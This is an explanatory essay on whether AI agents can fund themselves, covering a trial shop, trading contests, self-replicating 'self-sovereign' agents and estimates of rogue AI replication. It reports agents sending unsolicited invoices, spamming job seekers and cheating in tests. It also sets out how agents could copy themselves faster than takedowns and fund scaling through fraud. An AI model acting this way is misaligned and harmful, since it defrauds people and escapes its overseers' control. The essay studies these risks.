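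Under either reading, cheating would not give an agent lasting income. If models cheat only in games, they will earn less in real markets than in Vending-Bench. If they also cheat in real markets, they may earn more for a while, until suppliers and customers stop dealing with them. etailment reports that Petersson mentioned tests in which more ruthless models made more profit, so an agent that pursued only profit could have a reason to cheat.

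### Who pays for the losses

Andon Labs pays for the losses and does not need the shop to make money. Its backers include the startup investor Y Combinator. The founders told Observer that they use the shop to find out what Luna can and cannot handle, and to build better tests of AI. Andon Labs similarly describes the café as a controlled environment for finding failures rather than a commercial venture. The company gets data and a great deal of press coverage for its money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing, and admits that articles about it help the company.

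Luna depends completely on Andon Labs' backing to stay open. The shop loses about $8,000 a month, and at that rate the $60,000 in its account in September 2026 would run out in spring 2027. The lease runs for two more years after that, and the rent alone comes to $270,000 over the full term. An ordinary shareholder would probably have closed the shop by now, but Andon Labs plans to keep it open for all three years.

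Andon Labs once worked only on dangerous capabilities, testing for instance whether AIs could remove their own safeguards or run large phishing campaigns. It worried most that an AI could acquire resources on its own by running businesses. A well-behaved model running a business under human control could make goods much cheaper, but an AI with its own goals could use the same skills to accumulate money for them. Andon Labs says it built Vending-Bench to find out whether people should worry about losing control to AI, and chose a vending machine because it was the simplest business it could think of.

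In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, a system it had developed internally for more than a year, to others. Pion lets people hand a business to agents that have email, a phone, a browser, a bank account and a secure computer to work on. According to iXBT (2026), a Russian technology site, a person sets the general direction, and an agent called Andonos passes tasks to other agents and reports back. The person can intervene at any level but does not have to. Pion has a waiting list, and Andon Labs says automated monitoring of the agents is its highest priority.

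Andon Labs wants to see agents try many more kinds of business than it could run itself, and to learn when AI systems will be able to acquire resources in the real world without help. The businesses it ran on Pion were still losing money when Pion launched. Other people can now supply the seed money and bear the losses, although Andon Labs offers grants to some of the teams that test Pion.

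## Trading: growing a stake in financial markets

A trader needs no customers, so an AI that traded for itself would avoid the problem that sank sales at Andon Market. But its income would depend on how much money it already had, whereas a freelancer's fee for a logo does not. A 20% annual return is $400 on $2,000 and $400,000 on $2 million. At that rate, $2,000 would take about 34 years to reach $1 million. An agent could try to raise a larger stake by selling its own crypto tokens, but *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) found that holders of such tokens had collectively lost $191.7 million.

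Running costs also take a much larger share of a small stake. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, had several models repeat 416 trading decisions. Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61, or about 49 cents per decision. An agent that made a decision every two and a half minutes at that price would spend about $280 a day, which is 2.8% of a $10,000 stake but only 0.003% of $10 million. The cheaper qwen3.7-plus, at 2 cents per decision, would still use up about 42% of a $10,000 stake in a year at the same pace.

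### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade without human help for 17 days. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains the rules of the contest, Alpha Arena. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts have no end date and gain or lose value with the price of a coin. A trader can go long, which pays if the price rises, or short, which pays if it falls. The contest also allowed leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money put up, in this case up to 20 times larger.

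Every two to three minutes, each model received the same instructions, recent prices and trading volumes, and the state of its own account, but no news. It could open, hold or close a position, and it chose the size, leverage and exit prices. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports the returns.

| Model | Return | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,232 |
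| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $6,919 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,470 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $4,329 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $3,734 |

Together the models turned $60,000 into about $43,200, a loss of 28%.

Fees had been the main problem in Nof1's trial runs, where the models kept taking profits too small to cover them. Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades with a planned exit. Even so, Gemini made 238 trades in the contest, while Qwen made 43. Leverage makes frequent trading more expensive because the exchange charges its fee on the whole position. If the fee is 0.05% to open a position and the same to close it, a trade five times the size of the account costs 0.5% of the account. At that rate, 100 trades would use up almost 40% of the account even if prices never moved.

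Nof1 held a second round, Season 1.5, over two weeks in November and December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology shares in four parallel contests, starting each with $10,000. One contest had no extra rules, one strictly limited losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one allowed high leverage. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, the combined $320,000 shrank by about a third, and only six of the 32 results were profitable.

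The winner, Grok 4.20, gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests, according to a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, reproduced in ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. The other seven models therefore made a profit in only two of their 28 attempts. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Grok gained almost 35% with 158 trades, while Qwen, the winner of the first season, traded 1,418 times.

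Nof1 raised $15 million from investors in May 2026, and Season 2 had not started by late November. The company plans to test a model of its own, with web search and more time to reason. Azhang says that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade does not work yet.

### Whether the winners were lucky

DeepSeek was up 40% after two days, according to CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025), and ended up 5%. At its early peak it had about $14,000 in its account and positions worth $73,000, or roughly five times as much. If the coins it held moved by 3% on a typical day, its account moved by about 15%. Daily swings of that size typically add up to

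15% × √17 ≈ 62%

over 17 days, in either direction. Qwen and GPT-5 finished 85 percentage points apart, so luck alone could explain the gap. Nof1 had warned beforehand that early successes might be luck and that a single season could not identify the best trader.

Grok 4.20's four profits look more convincing. If each result independently had a 6-in-32 chance of being profitable, there would be about a 1% chance that at least one of the eight models would profit in all four contests. But the contests covered the same two weeks and the same few shares, so one good bet on the market could have produced all four profits.

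Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 arenas in which AIs trade. Every arena had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Even a small contest can easily produce a profitable model, because if eight models each have an independent 30% chance of making a profit, there is a 94% chance that at least one will.

### Tests on markets the models had not read about

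A researcher could test a model on many years of past prices to get a larger sample, but the model may have learned what happened from its training data. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved in 2022 without showing it any data. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking of the moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25.

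Wang therefore included a test period from 2 January to 11 November 2026. The training data for three of the six models ended before this period, and for the other three it ended between January and June. Each agent started with a simulated $100,000 and could trade shares in 56 large US companies once a week. The models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index gained 12.1% and a mechanical rule that bought rising shares made 19%.

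The agents had kept 43% of their money out of shares on an average day, which lowers returns in a rising market. To separate this effect from their skill at choosing shares, Wang calculated each agent's alpha, the return left after subtracting what it would have earned by holding the market and common types of share in the same proportions. Across 91 runs, which also covered 2020 and 2022, alpha averaged −2.3% a year, and Wang could not distinguish it from zero in any run. The agents bought shares in companies with good news, but they did just as well when Wang hid the headlines or swapped them between companies.

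Wang tested only small and mid-sized models, but some evidence suggests that larger ones would not do much better. In the 416 repeated decisions, Barton and colleagues found no clear difference in the quality of three leading models' choices, although one model cost 25 times as much as another. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, let five leading models trade at live prices with simulated money for 30 days, and pairs of models swapped places in the rankings 19 to 29 times, depending on the set-up. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, varied how much three models reasoned about US shares in 2024 and found that longer reasoning brought no dependable gain after trading costs.

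Agents have also done badly with real money. Barton and colleagues followed 3,505 agents that traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. The median agent ended with 49% of its stake, and 16% of the agents made a profit. Users still withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, so the worst losses were probably in small accounts. The agents paid 2.3% on every trade and traded memecoins, very risky tokens with no business behind them, so any trader would have found it hard to profit.

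On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. In *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), six leading models each traded $10,000 for 57 days on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and all of them lost between 16% and 31%. The choice of market seems to make a large difference. *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that over one month the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, a competitor where they could choose from the whole range of contracts. *Beyond Forecasting* also notes that leading models can estimate probabilities about as well as the market consensus and still lose money. A trader whose forecasts only match the price has no reason to expect a profit, and still pays fees.

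### How a profitable strategy can shrink the stake

Even a strategy with a positive average return can lose most of a trader's money if its results vary too much. If the return in one round is R, the logarithm of the stake grows by ln(1 + R), which is roughly R − R²/2. Averaged over many rounds, this gives a long-run growth rate of about

g ≈ μ − σ²/2

where μ is the average return and σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely the returns scatter around their average. The approximation works best when returns are small.

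Suppose a strategy gains 50% or loses 40% in each round, with equal chances. Its average return is 5%. Each outcome is 45 percentage points from that average, so the variance is 0.45², or about 0.20, and

g ≈ 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05.

If a trader has equal chances of gaining 50% or losing 40% of the stake each round, a win followed by a loss turns $10,000 into $15,000 and then $9,000, a decline of about 5% per round. After 20 rounds, traders who started with $10,000 would have about $26,500 on average, but one with ten wins and ten losses would have only $3,500. Three out of four would have lost money. A few very lucky traders raise the average, and an AI with a single stake cannot count on being one of them.

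The trader can fix this by putting only part of its stake into each round. Under the Kelly criterion, the best share is roughly μ/σ², or about 25% here.

| Share of the stake in each round | $10,000 after one win and one loss | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $10,125 | +0.6% |
| 50% | $10,000 | 0% |
| 100% | $9,000 | −5.1% |
| 150%, with borrowed money | $7,000 | −16.3% |
| 250%, with borrowed money | $0 | Ruin at the first loss |

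A strategy that earns 5% on average therefore grows the stake by at most 0.6% a round. Betting twice the best share eliminates that growth, which is dangerous for a trader that is unsure of its own skill. If a trader following the rule thinks its average return is 10% when it is really 5%, it will bet about 50% of its stake, and the stake won't grow. Wang's results suggest that an agent may not be able to tell which figure is right even after a year of trading.

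The best share also falls quickly as prices become more volatile. If price swings double in size and the average return stays the same, the trader should cut its position to a quarter of what it was. Barton and colleagues studied a second group of agents, most of them trading simulated money at live prices, and found that they made no such adjustment. Their median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets, although prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile sixth of their trades as in the calmest. The median trade lost 0.1% in the calmest markets and 1% in the most volatile.

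The same arithmetic applies to DeepSeek's position in Alpha Arena. With daily swings of 15%, half the variance is about 1.1%, so the account needed to gain an average of about 1.1% a day to avoid shrinking in the long run.

### How much money a strategy can absorb

Large orders move prices against the trader. In Wang's benchmark, this cost, as a percentage of the order, equals the stock's typical daily price move multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. Suppose a stock moves 2% a day, $1 billion of it changes hands daily, and an agent expects to gain 0.2% on a trade before this cost. The agent pays the cost when it buys and again when it sells, so it would expect to break even on a $2.5 million order and lose money on a larger one.

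| Order | Expected gain | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $20 | $1 | $19 |
| $1.1 million | $2,200 | $1,460 | $740 |
| $2.5 million | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $5 million | $10,000 | $14,140 | −$4,140 |

The agent cannot make more than about $740 on this trade, however much money it has. To earn more, it has to find other trades like it, much as the freelancer had to find more jobs.

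Easy profits also tend to be in small markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared poll-based election forecasts with prices on Kalshi. One forecasting model clearly beat the market on individual House races, which attracted less than 0.1% of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. No model would have made money on the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million.

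Every trade also needs someone on the other side. With perpetual futures, one trader's gain is another's loss, and the exchange takes fees from both. Shareholders can all gain when companies prosper, but anyone who earns more than the market as a whole does so at other investors' expense. Those investors may change their behaviour or run out of money. So far the AIs have lost more often than they have won. The second group of agents that Barton and colleagues followed made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of small traders on the same exchange.

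Agents that use the same model also compete for the same trades. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the agents trading memecoins bought the same token within an hour. Later buyers presumably paid more, and selling together would push the price back down. Trading programs are easy to copy. HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid* reports that 124,000 users have starred one free program, TradingAgents, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

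### Borrowing brings lenders back

Borrowing lets an agent with a small stake make larger trades, but it also gives the lender some power over the agent's money. Suppose an agent has $10,000, borrows another $10,000 from its broker and buys $20,000 worth of shares, which serve as security for the loan. If the shares fall by 30%, they are worth $14,000. After subtracting the loan, the agent has $4,000, or 29% of the shares' value. If the broker requires at least 30%, it can demand more money or sell the shares. An agent that had not borrowed would have $7,000 left and could wait for prices to recover. If they did, it would have its $10,000 back, while a borrower whose broker had sold everything would still have $4,000.

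Brokers can act much faster than the company lenders that Ebsim and colleagues studied, who usually waive a breach and negotiate. A broker already holds the shares, so it can sell them without going to court or finding a buyer for a factory.

Perpetual futures work similarly, although no one lends the trader cash. The trader deposits collateral, and the exchange closes the position before losses exceed it. Nof1 published one such trade from Alpha Arena. Claude had about $10,260 in its account and bought bitcoin contracts worth $67,000, putting up about $3,350 as collateral. The exchange would have closed the position if bitcoin had fallen by 3.8%. The price rose, and Claude made about $1,800, or 18% of its account, in under 16 hours. It still finished the season with a loss of 31%.

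Forced closures can cause most of a trader's losses. In the second group that Barton and colleagues studied, they ended only 3.2% of positions but caused 74% of gross losses. Forced sales also lower prices, which can trigger more forced sales. In October 2025, according to HeadTopics, exchanges forcibly closed $19 billion in crypto positions in less than a day. An AI that trades only its own money avoids the risk of forced closure but has to accept slower growth.

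### What a more capable AI might find

The public contests may understate what AI can do. Moran expects the same agents to perform better inside a good hedge fund, where they would have private research and get better prices for their trades. Better software around the model would help too. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved results by an average of 0.39% per position, but the agents would still not have been profitable. In late 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha. The firm's founder says that models tend to improve with each release.

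Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, has seen no AI trading program with a lasting advantage. But he argues that beginners sometimes notice what established firms miss, and that anyone who finds a working strategy will keep it secret. If he is right, failures will be overrepresented in public results. A model far better than those available to other traders might find patterns nobody else has seen, and it could trade on many small ones at once to get around the limits on any single trade.

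Established firms are using AI as well. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* reports that the investment company Man Group has agents that propose and test trading ideas, and that about 95% of investment teams at the hedge fund Balyasny use its internal AI research system. An outsider with the same models would have less data and money, so it would need a better model, and its advantage might last only until these firms got one too.

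A high return in one contest would be weak evidence of such an advantage. In Wang's tests, the alpha from one year of trading had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so an agent would need an alpha of roughly 14% that year to be distinguishable from a lucky one. An agent whose true alpha was 5% a year would need more than eight years of trading. Researchers could learn faster from an agent that makes many independent trades, provided they choose it before seeing its results. The agent would have to make money after fees and token costs, in both rising and falling markets, and keep doing so as its stake grew.

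## Agents set up to pay their own running costs

In most of the tests described so far, people kept paying for an agent's tokens even when it lost money. Some developers have tried removing that support by giving an agent a wallet and letting it run until it can no longer pay for its model and server.

### The self-sovereign agent

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Wenjie Qu, Xuandong Zhao, Jiaheng Zhang and Dawn Song define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, and that plans and acts online without continuing human involvement. It must also be able to change its methods when conditions change, and to move or copy itself to other machines so that no single party can easily shut it down.

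The agent earns money online, collects it in a cryptocurrency wallet and spends it on the model, tools and servers it runs on. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key can spend the money, so the agent does not need a bank account. Once it has saved enough, it rents another server, transfers its code, keys and memory, and starts a copy that can also earn money and copy itself. In the paper's example, an agent earns $5 for designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs. If a copy cost $20 to start, the agent could afford one after five posters.

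Copying protects the agent against losing its host. A group of copies survives if it starts new ones faster than people take them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

If hosting companies close three of an agent's copies each week and the agent starts four new ones, the group grows by one copy a week. If each new copy costs $20 to start, this growth requires a surplus of $80 a week. An agent that only breaks even would have no money to replace closed copies and would eventually lose them all.

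A developer could still keep some control over the copies through their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own earnings, all copies share a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the two that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the copies by withdrawing the money, much as an investor can refuse to provide more.

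In the March 2026 draft of the paper, Qu and colleagues stressed identity checks and other barriers to automated accounts, and the risk that someone tricks the agent into sending money or revealing secrets. In the April draft, they stressed errors that accumulate over long jobs and a shortage of tests that measure costs as well as revenue. In both drafts, they warned that an agent rewriting its own methods may break something that used to work.

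The researchers also interpreted the Remote Labor Index differently in the two drafts. In March they cited it as a sign that agents can earn enough to cover their costs, but in April they cited its low success rates as a sign that agents struggle to earn. Both interpretations have some basis, because the agents of 2025 seldom succeeded but cost very little to run.

Qu and colleagues worry most that an agent looking for income may find that spam, phishing or fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. It could also hire people to carry out physical tasks, including illegal ones. Once it has changed its methods and copied itself, a court might struggle to trace harm back to a particular person.

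Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of servers, making fully automated activity more expensive, and checking that participants are human in sensitive settings. They also say that authorities should be able to freeze an agent's funds, and that people who enable or profit from its deployment should remain liable. They think these measures would make such agents rarer but not prevent them altogether, since an agent can spread across providers and countries, and some people would release one even if it were illegal.

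### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton* is a free program that closely follows this design. Its developer, Sigil Wen, announced it in February 2026 as the first AI that earns its existence, improves itself and replicates without a human, according to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*.

A person installs the program, names the agent and writes its first instruction. The program creates a wallet for the agent. The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, for server time, web addresses and access to models such as Claude and GPT. When the balance gets low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. If the balance keeps falling, it uses the model as little as possible while it looks for income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with a surplus can start a copy of itself, put money in the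 copy's wallet and write the copy's first instruction.

The program's rules forbid spam, fraud and hacking, and require the agent to accept shutdown rather than do harm. Its creator can inspect every change it makes to its own code.

Automatons still depend heavily on people. Somebody has to put the seed money in the wallet, and the program includes a command for the creator to add more. The agents run on Conway Cloud, and Wen says he has been buying physical servers for it. Conway could therefore stop even an automaton with a full wallet by switching off its server, unless the agent had already moved elsewhere.

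No audited record of any automaton's earnings appears to exist. Conway Research describes how the agents can make money but publishes no financial accounts, and Pplware reports no earnings either. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the project, apparently because it gives an AI something like a survival instinct.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a test of the copying half of the cycle. One person starts a server that delivers files, and the software then buys hosting for further servers. The researchers ran it on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the hosting market, which can show whether the payments and the copying work but not whether real customers would pay for the service.

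### What the payment records show

Automaton supports x402, a payment system that lets software buy things without an account. When an agent asks for a paid service, the seller's server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation, and an intermediary called a facilitator carries out the transfer and pays the network fee. Anyone can look up these transfers, so it is possible to estimate how much money moves through the agent economy.

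In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 280 days of x402 payments on the Base blockchain, ending in June 2026. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. In 21% of them, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet or the money only circulated within a closed group. Another 64% passed between wallets that seemed to be linked. A seller can make its service look popular by paying itself millions of times at almost no cost, because facilitators cover the fees.

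Agents cannot cover their running costs just by paying each other, so somebody outside the group has to pay. If two agents pay each other $1, each can report a dollar of revenue, but together they have no more money for servers than before. Ling and colleagues could trace only about $188,000 in payments to specific services, although up to $20.3 million might have been genuine.

Few sellers earned much. Of the 811 wallets traced from the main catalogue of x402 services, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. The median lifetime income of the 624 paid wallets was $3.96.

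Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found that 84,314 sellers on Base earned $639,049 from 16,892 buyers over 30 days. That is about five sellers for every buyer, and an average of $7.58 per seller. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one cheap model, so the average seller's monthly income would pay to run that model for less than eight hours.

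Much larger figures also circulate. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) attributes almost all of August's total to a single bridge, a service that moves money between blockchains, and roughly the price of a used car to AI agents.

These records leave out agents that take card payments and include sellers that are ordinary companies, so they are better evidence of this one market's size than of a typical agent's income.

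### Six agents with $600 each

The best-documented trial of agents that had to pay their own running costs began in late March 2026. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report giving six agents $600 each to keep themselves running on the open internet. The agents used several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None earned enough to continue before its money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers paid the agents an allowance of $15 a day.

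Early on, one agent woke every five minutes through the night and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. Longer gaps between wake-ups fixed this. The researchers also removed a standard instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, copying or resources. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but the extra activity brought in almost no money.

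One of the agents, sami, compiled its essays into a book, and in mid-June a stranger bought a copy for $5. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an agent had earned outside the tasks the researchers set. Three sales a day would have covered the allowance.

About ten days earlier, the agent, samiopenlife, had published its own accounts in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*. It reported spending about $2,370 over 75 days and earning $50, or 2% of its spending. The $50 came from an early software project, possibly one that the researchers had assigned. The spending is hard to reconcile with the paper, which implies that sami should have received only $1,035 by that date ($600 plus 29 days of allowance). Either people paid other bills for it or its figures are wrong.

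Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on the agents, which were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding work that would support them. Websites also made it harder for the agents to earn money by asking for phone numbers and proof that the user was human, so people had to create the agents' accounts. According to samiopenlife, one publishing site banned the agent, GitHub suspended it and a job market rejected all its bids.

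The trial also showed a risk of manipulation. An agent called liv took an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. The agents later began keeping a trust rating for each contact. They also devised a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent whose host had failed. The researchers did not see any agent try to escape their control or seize resources, but they were monitoring the agents and could stop any of them.

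### Three days to make as much money as possible

Newer models did no better in a much shorter trial. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents a computer, a payment account and $300 each, and told them to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours they had no revenue except $5 that one agent had paid itself. Three days is a short time to find a customer, but the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted only 11 genuine visitors.

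The company also paid about $2,800 for tokens, or $133 per agent per day. An agent that had to cover that daily cost from its $300 would have run out of money on the third day.

Two of the agents behaved much as Qu and colleagues had feared. One, based on Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and repeatedly sent them advertisements for a CV-writing service. Another, based on Qwen 3.8, offered to check people's code. When email providers blocked its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate sales method.

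Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, which averaged $247. If one person had paid, the money would have covered the agent's tokens for almost two days. A dishonest agent might need very few victims to keep running, at least until people complained to the payment company.

### Small trials

Individuals have run many smaller trials, and most accounts come from the owner or the agent itself. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner of an agent called Earendel asks it to earn $750 for a computer. In *Survival Diary of an AI Agent*, dohko (2026) has a $140 server bill and a deadline. *I am an autonomous AI agent* covers ten weeks of selling set-up files for coding assistants. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent called Tally.

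| Agent | What people provided | Time | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earendel | $50 | 1 day | $3.55 |
| Dohko | A server | 3 weeks | $0 |
| Seller of set-up files | no figure | 10 weeks | $54 |
| Tally | $100 and the accounts | 2 days | $0 |

Earendel, an AI agent, gave away a collection of prompts for AI models and let people pay if they liked. On the first day, 43 people downloaded it and one paid. The owner then wrote a Reddit post that drew more than 200,000 views, and eight people paid. The owner says the agent got its computer, but that a person found the audience.

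These agents could easily make things to sell. Dohko produced more than 100 resources for programmers in its first week but had sold nothing two weeks later. The agent in *I am an autonomous AI agent* concluded that publishing more had not brought more buyers.

Other agents are already crowding the market for small paid jobs. *I'm an AI with $25 and a mission*, from Elif's Newsletter, describes coding tasks that paid $50 to $100 and attracted 10 to 25 competing entries, mostly from AI agents. If every entry had an equal chance, each would earn $2 to $10 on average, before subtracting the cost of the attempt. One project's anti-spam program also blocked the agent's account.

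Published trials probably make these agents look more successful than they are. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent $50 and ten of the agents earn it back. If all ten owners write about it, but only 20 of the other 990 do, a third of the published trials will be successes although the true rate is 1%. Some failures do get attention, because an agent about to run out of money makes a good story. An agent that sells nothing makes a less interesting one. Tally found an agent that had been in business for about 200 days with no revenue.

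Retellings can also make an agent seem more self-sufficient than it was. Enterprise DNA's newsletter *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* describes OpenLife as an experiment in which five agents died and sami survived by freelancing, but the researchers' allowance was also keeping sami alive. The newsletter warns that its source is a single thread on X.

### Gifts, tokens and curiosity

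Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, became far richer than any of these agents. Its wealth came from gifts and a speculative memecoin. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives it as an early, partial example of the idea and cites a 2025 BBC article that calls it a crypto millionaire.

That kind of wealth is less secure than it looks. Suppose an agent holds a million tokens and the last buyer paid $1 for one. On paper it has $1 million, but if it tries to sell them all, the price will fall, perhaps to almost nothing. Whatever it receives comes from buyers who hope to sell at a higher price later. Most of them probably don't manage to, since Yu and colleagues found that holders of AI agents' tokens had lost money overall.

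mycel's *agent economy report* (February 2026), a weak source, found signs of revenue at only two of at least 27 registered agents. One earned an estimated $10 to $50 a month selling betting signals. The other earned an estimated $50 to $200 a month in trading fees from a token, an income that depended on people continuing to trade it.

People have funded some AI agents out of curiosity about them. In September 2026 an agent called Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, the Cambridge AI ethicist, to ask for small paid jobs. Pip ran on iLands, a platform where agents pay for their activity with a limited supply of credits, and it expected its credits to run out in about two and a half months. According to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, Shevlin posted the email on X, and a reader gave Pip a $20 job. Pip then earned $50 for an account of what it is like to be an AI agent. smartmania's *AI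 agent chtěl začít vydělávat* reports that Shevlin himself paid the $50, for a two-page text about Pip's life so far.

Pip did some work for the money, but few people would have paid $50 for two pages from an agent they had not heard of. The same is true of sami's essays and Tally's $39 guide to running an agent like Tally, so a large part of what each agent sells is the experiment itself.

### Which income could support thousands of agents

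Income from novelty would disappear quickly if many agents depended on it. iLands already has about 80,000 active agents, and newmoney, citing the journal *Nature*, reports that researchers are receiving floods of requests for money or time. The first such email amused people enough to earn Pip $70, which the thousandth is unlikely to do.

Gifts have a similar limit. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes four agents that raised $2,000 for charity in 30 days, while the public could watch them and talk to them in a chat room. That was $500 per agent, more than OpenLife's allowance for a month, but the donors were giving to charity and might have given less to pay an agent's bills. If the $2,000 were split among all the agents on iLands, each would get 2.5 cents.

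A speculative token can make one agent rich, but every additional token competes for the same buyers. As a group, the buyers lose whatever the agents and exchanges take out, so they would have to keep bringing in new money for the agents to keep earning.

Only sales to customers could plausibly support thousands of agents for long, because a client who needs a program fixed will pay whether or not the seller is a novelty. The trials included very few such sales. If each agent on iLands needed one $20 job a month, clients would have to spend $1.6 million a month, 2.5 times all the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted. The wider freelance market is much larger, but agents would have to compete in it with people and each other. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts that competition will push down the price of online gig work until it covers only an agent's running costs, and that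 many agents will turn to crime for a better margin.

Weak models may partly explain the weak results so far. OpenLife's agents ran on models from early 2026. A more capable agent might find customers without a person's help. Qu and colleagues add that even a few self-financing agents could matter a lot, as a few early computer viruses did.

### When a backer gives the money away

People supplied the seed money and accounts for Tally and the agents at OpenLife and Bottleneck Labs. Earendel's owner and Shevlin also brought in customers. These backers could refuse to put in more money, as an investor can, and most could also switch the agent off.

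A backer who wanted an agent to be independent could give up that control. Hyperdimensional's author has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release groups of self-sovereign agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper, describes how an agent could create its keys inside sealed hardware so that not even the person who started it could take its money.

Such an agent might survive running out of money. On iLands, an agent that has used up its credits enters a state called Deep Rest with its memory intact, and anyone can pay to wake it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* extends this idea to agents with no owner, arguing that a stranger could restart a bankrupt one with a small gift if its code and memory survive.

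## Estimates of how far an AI outside human control could grow on its own income

None of the agents in these trials earned enough to grow. The idea that an AI could become very large on its own earnings is older than the trials, and the people who developed it had much more capable AIs in mind.

### From superintelligence to rogue replication

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI so far ahead of people that it would have "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in a summary of these powers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that such an AI could quickly make vast wealth for itself or its human allies, hack computers, manipulate people and invent weapons.

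Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous even without superhuman abilities. He supposes that around 2036 a company develops an AI about as capable as a person working remotely. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could do paid work or trade in financial markets and spend the money on hardware to run more copies, until there were billions of them. They could also research how to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

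In Karnofsky's argument, the first several hundred million copies of the AI run on hardware the company has already paid for. An AI that escaped with nothing would have to earn the money for that much hardware, and his figures do not show whether it could.

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined rogue replication, in which AI agents run and multiply without human control. The agents earn money, use it to rent or buy compute, and run more copies, which earn more money. METR said that 5% of one existing fraud market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If that means at least $200 million, the whole market is worth at least $4 billion a year. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale.

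### How many copies the money would buy

The number of copies depends on the size of the model and the price of the hardware. Suppose the agents use a very large model that has to be spread over 20 machines. Each machine has eight graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Together the machines write 15,000 tokens a second, and each copy of the AI needs 50, so 300 copies can work at once. If each processor rents for $2 an hour, the group of machines costs

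160 × $2 = $320 an hour

or about $2.8 million a year. An income of $200 million would pay for about 71 such groups and roughly 21,000 copies. Since the copies never sleep, they would put in as many hours as more than 90,000 full-time workers.

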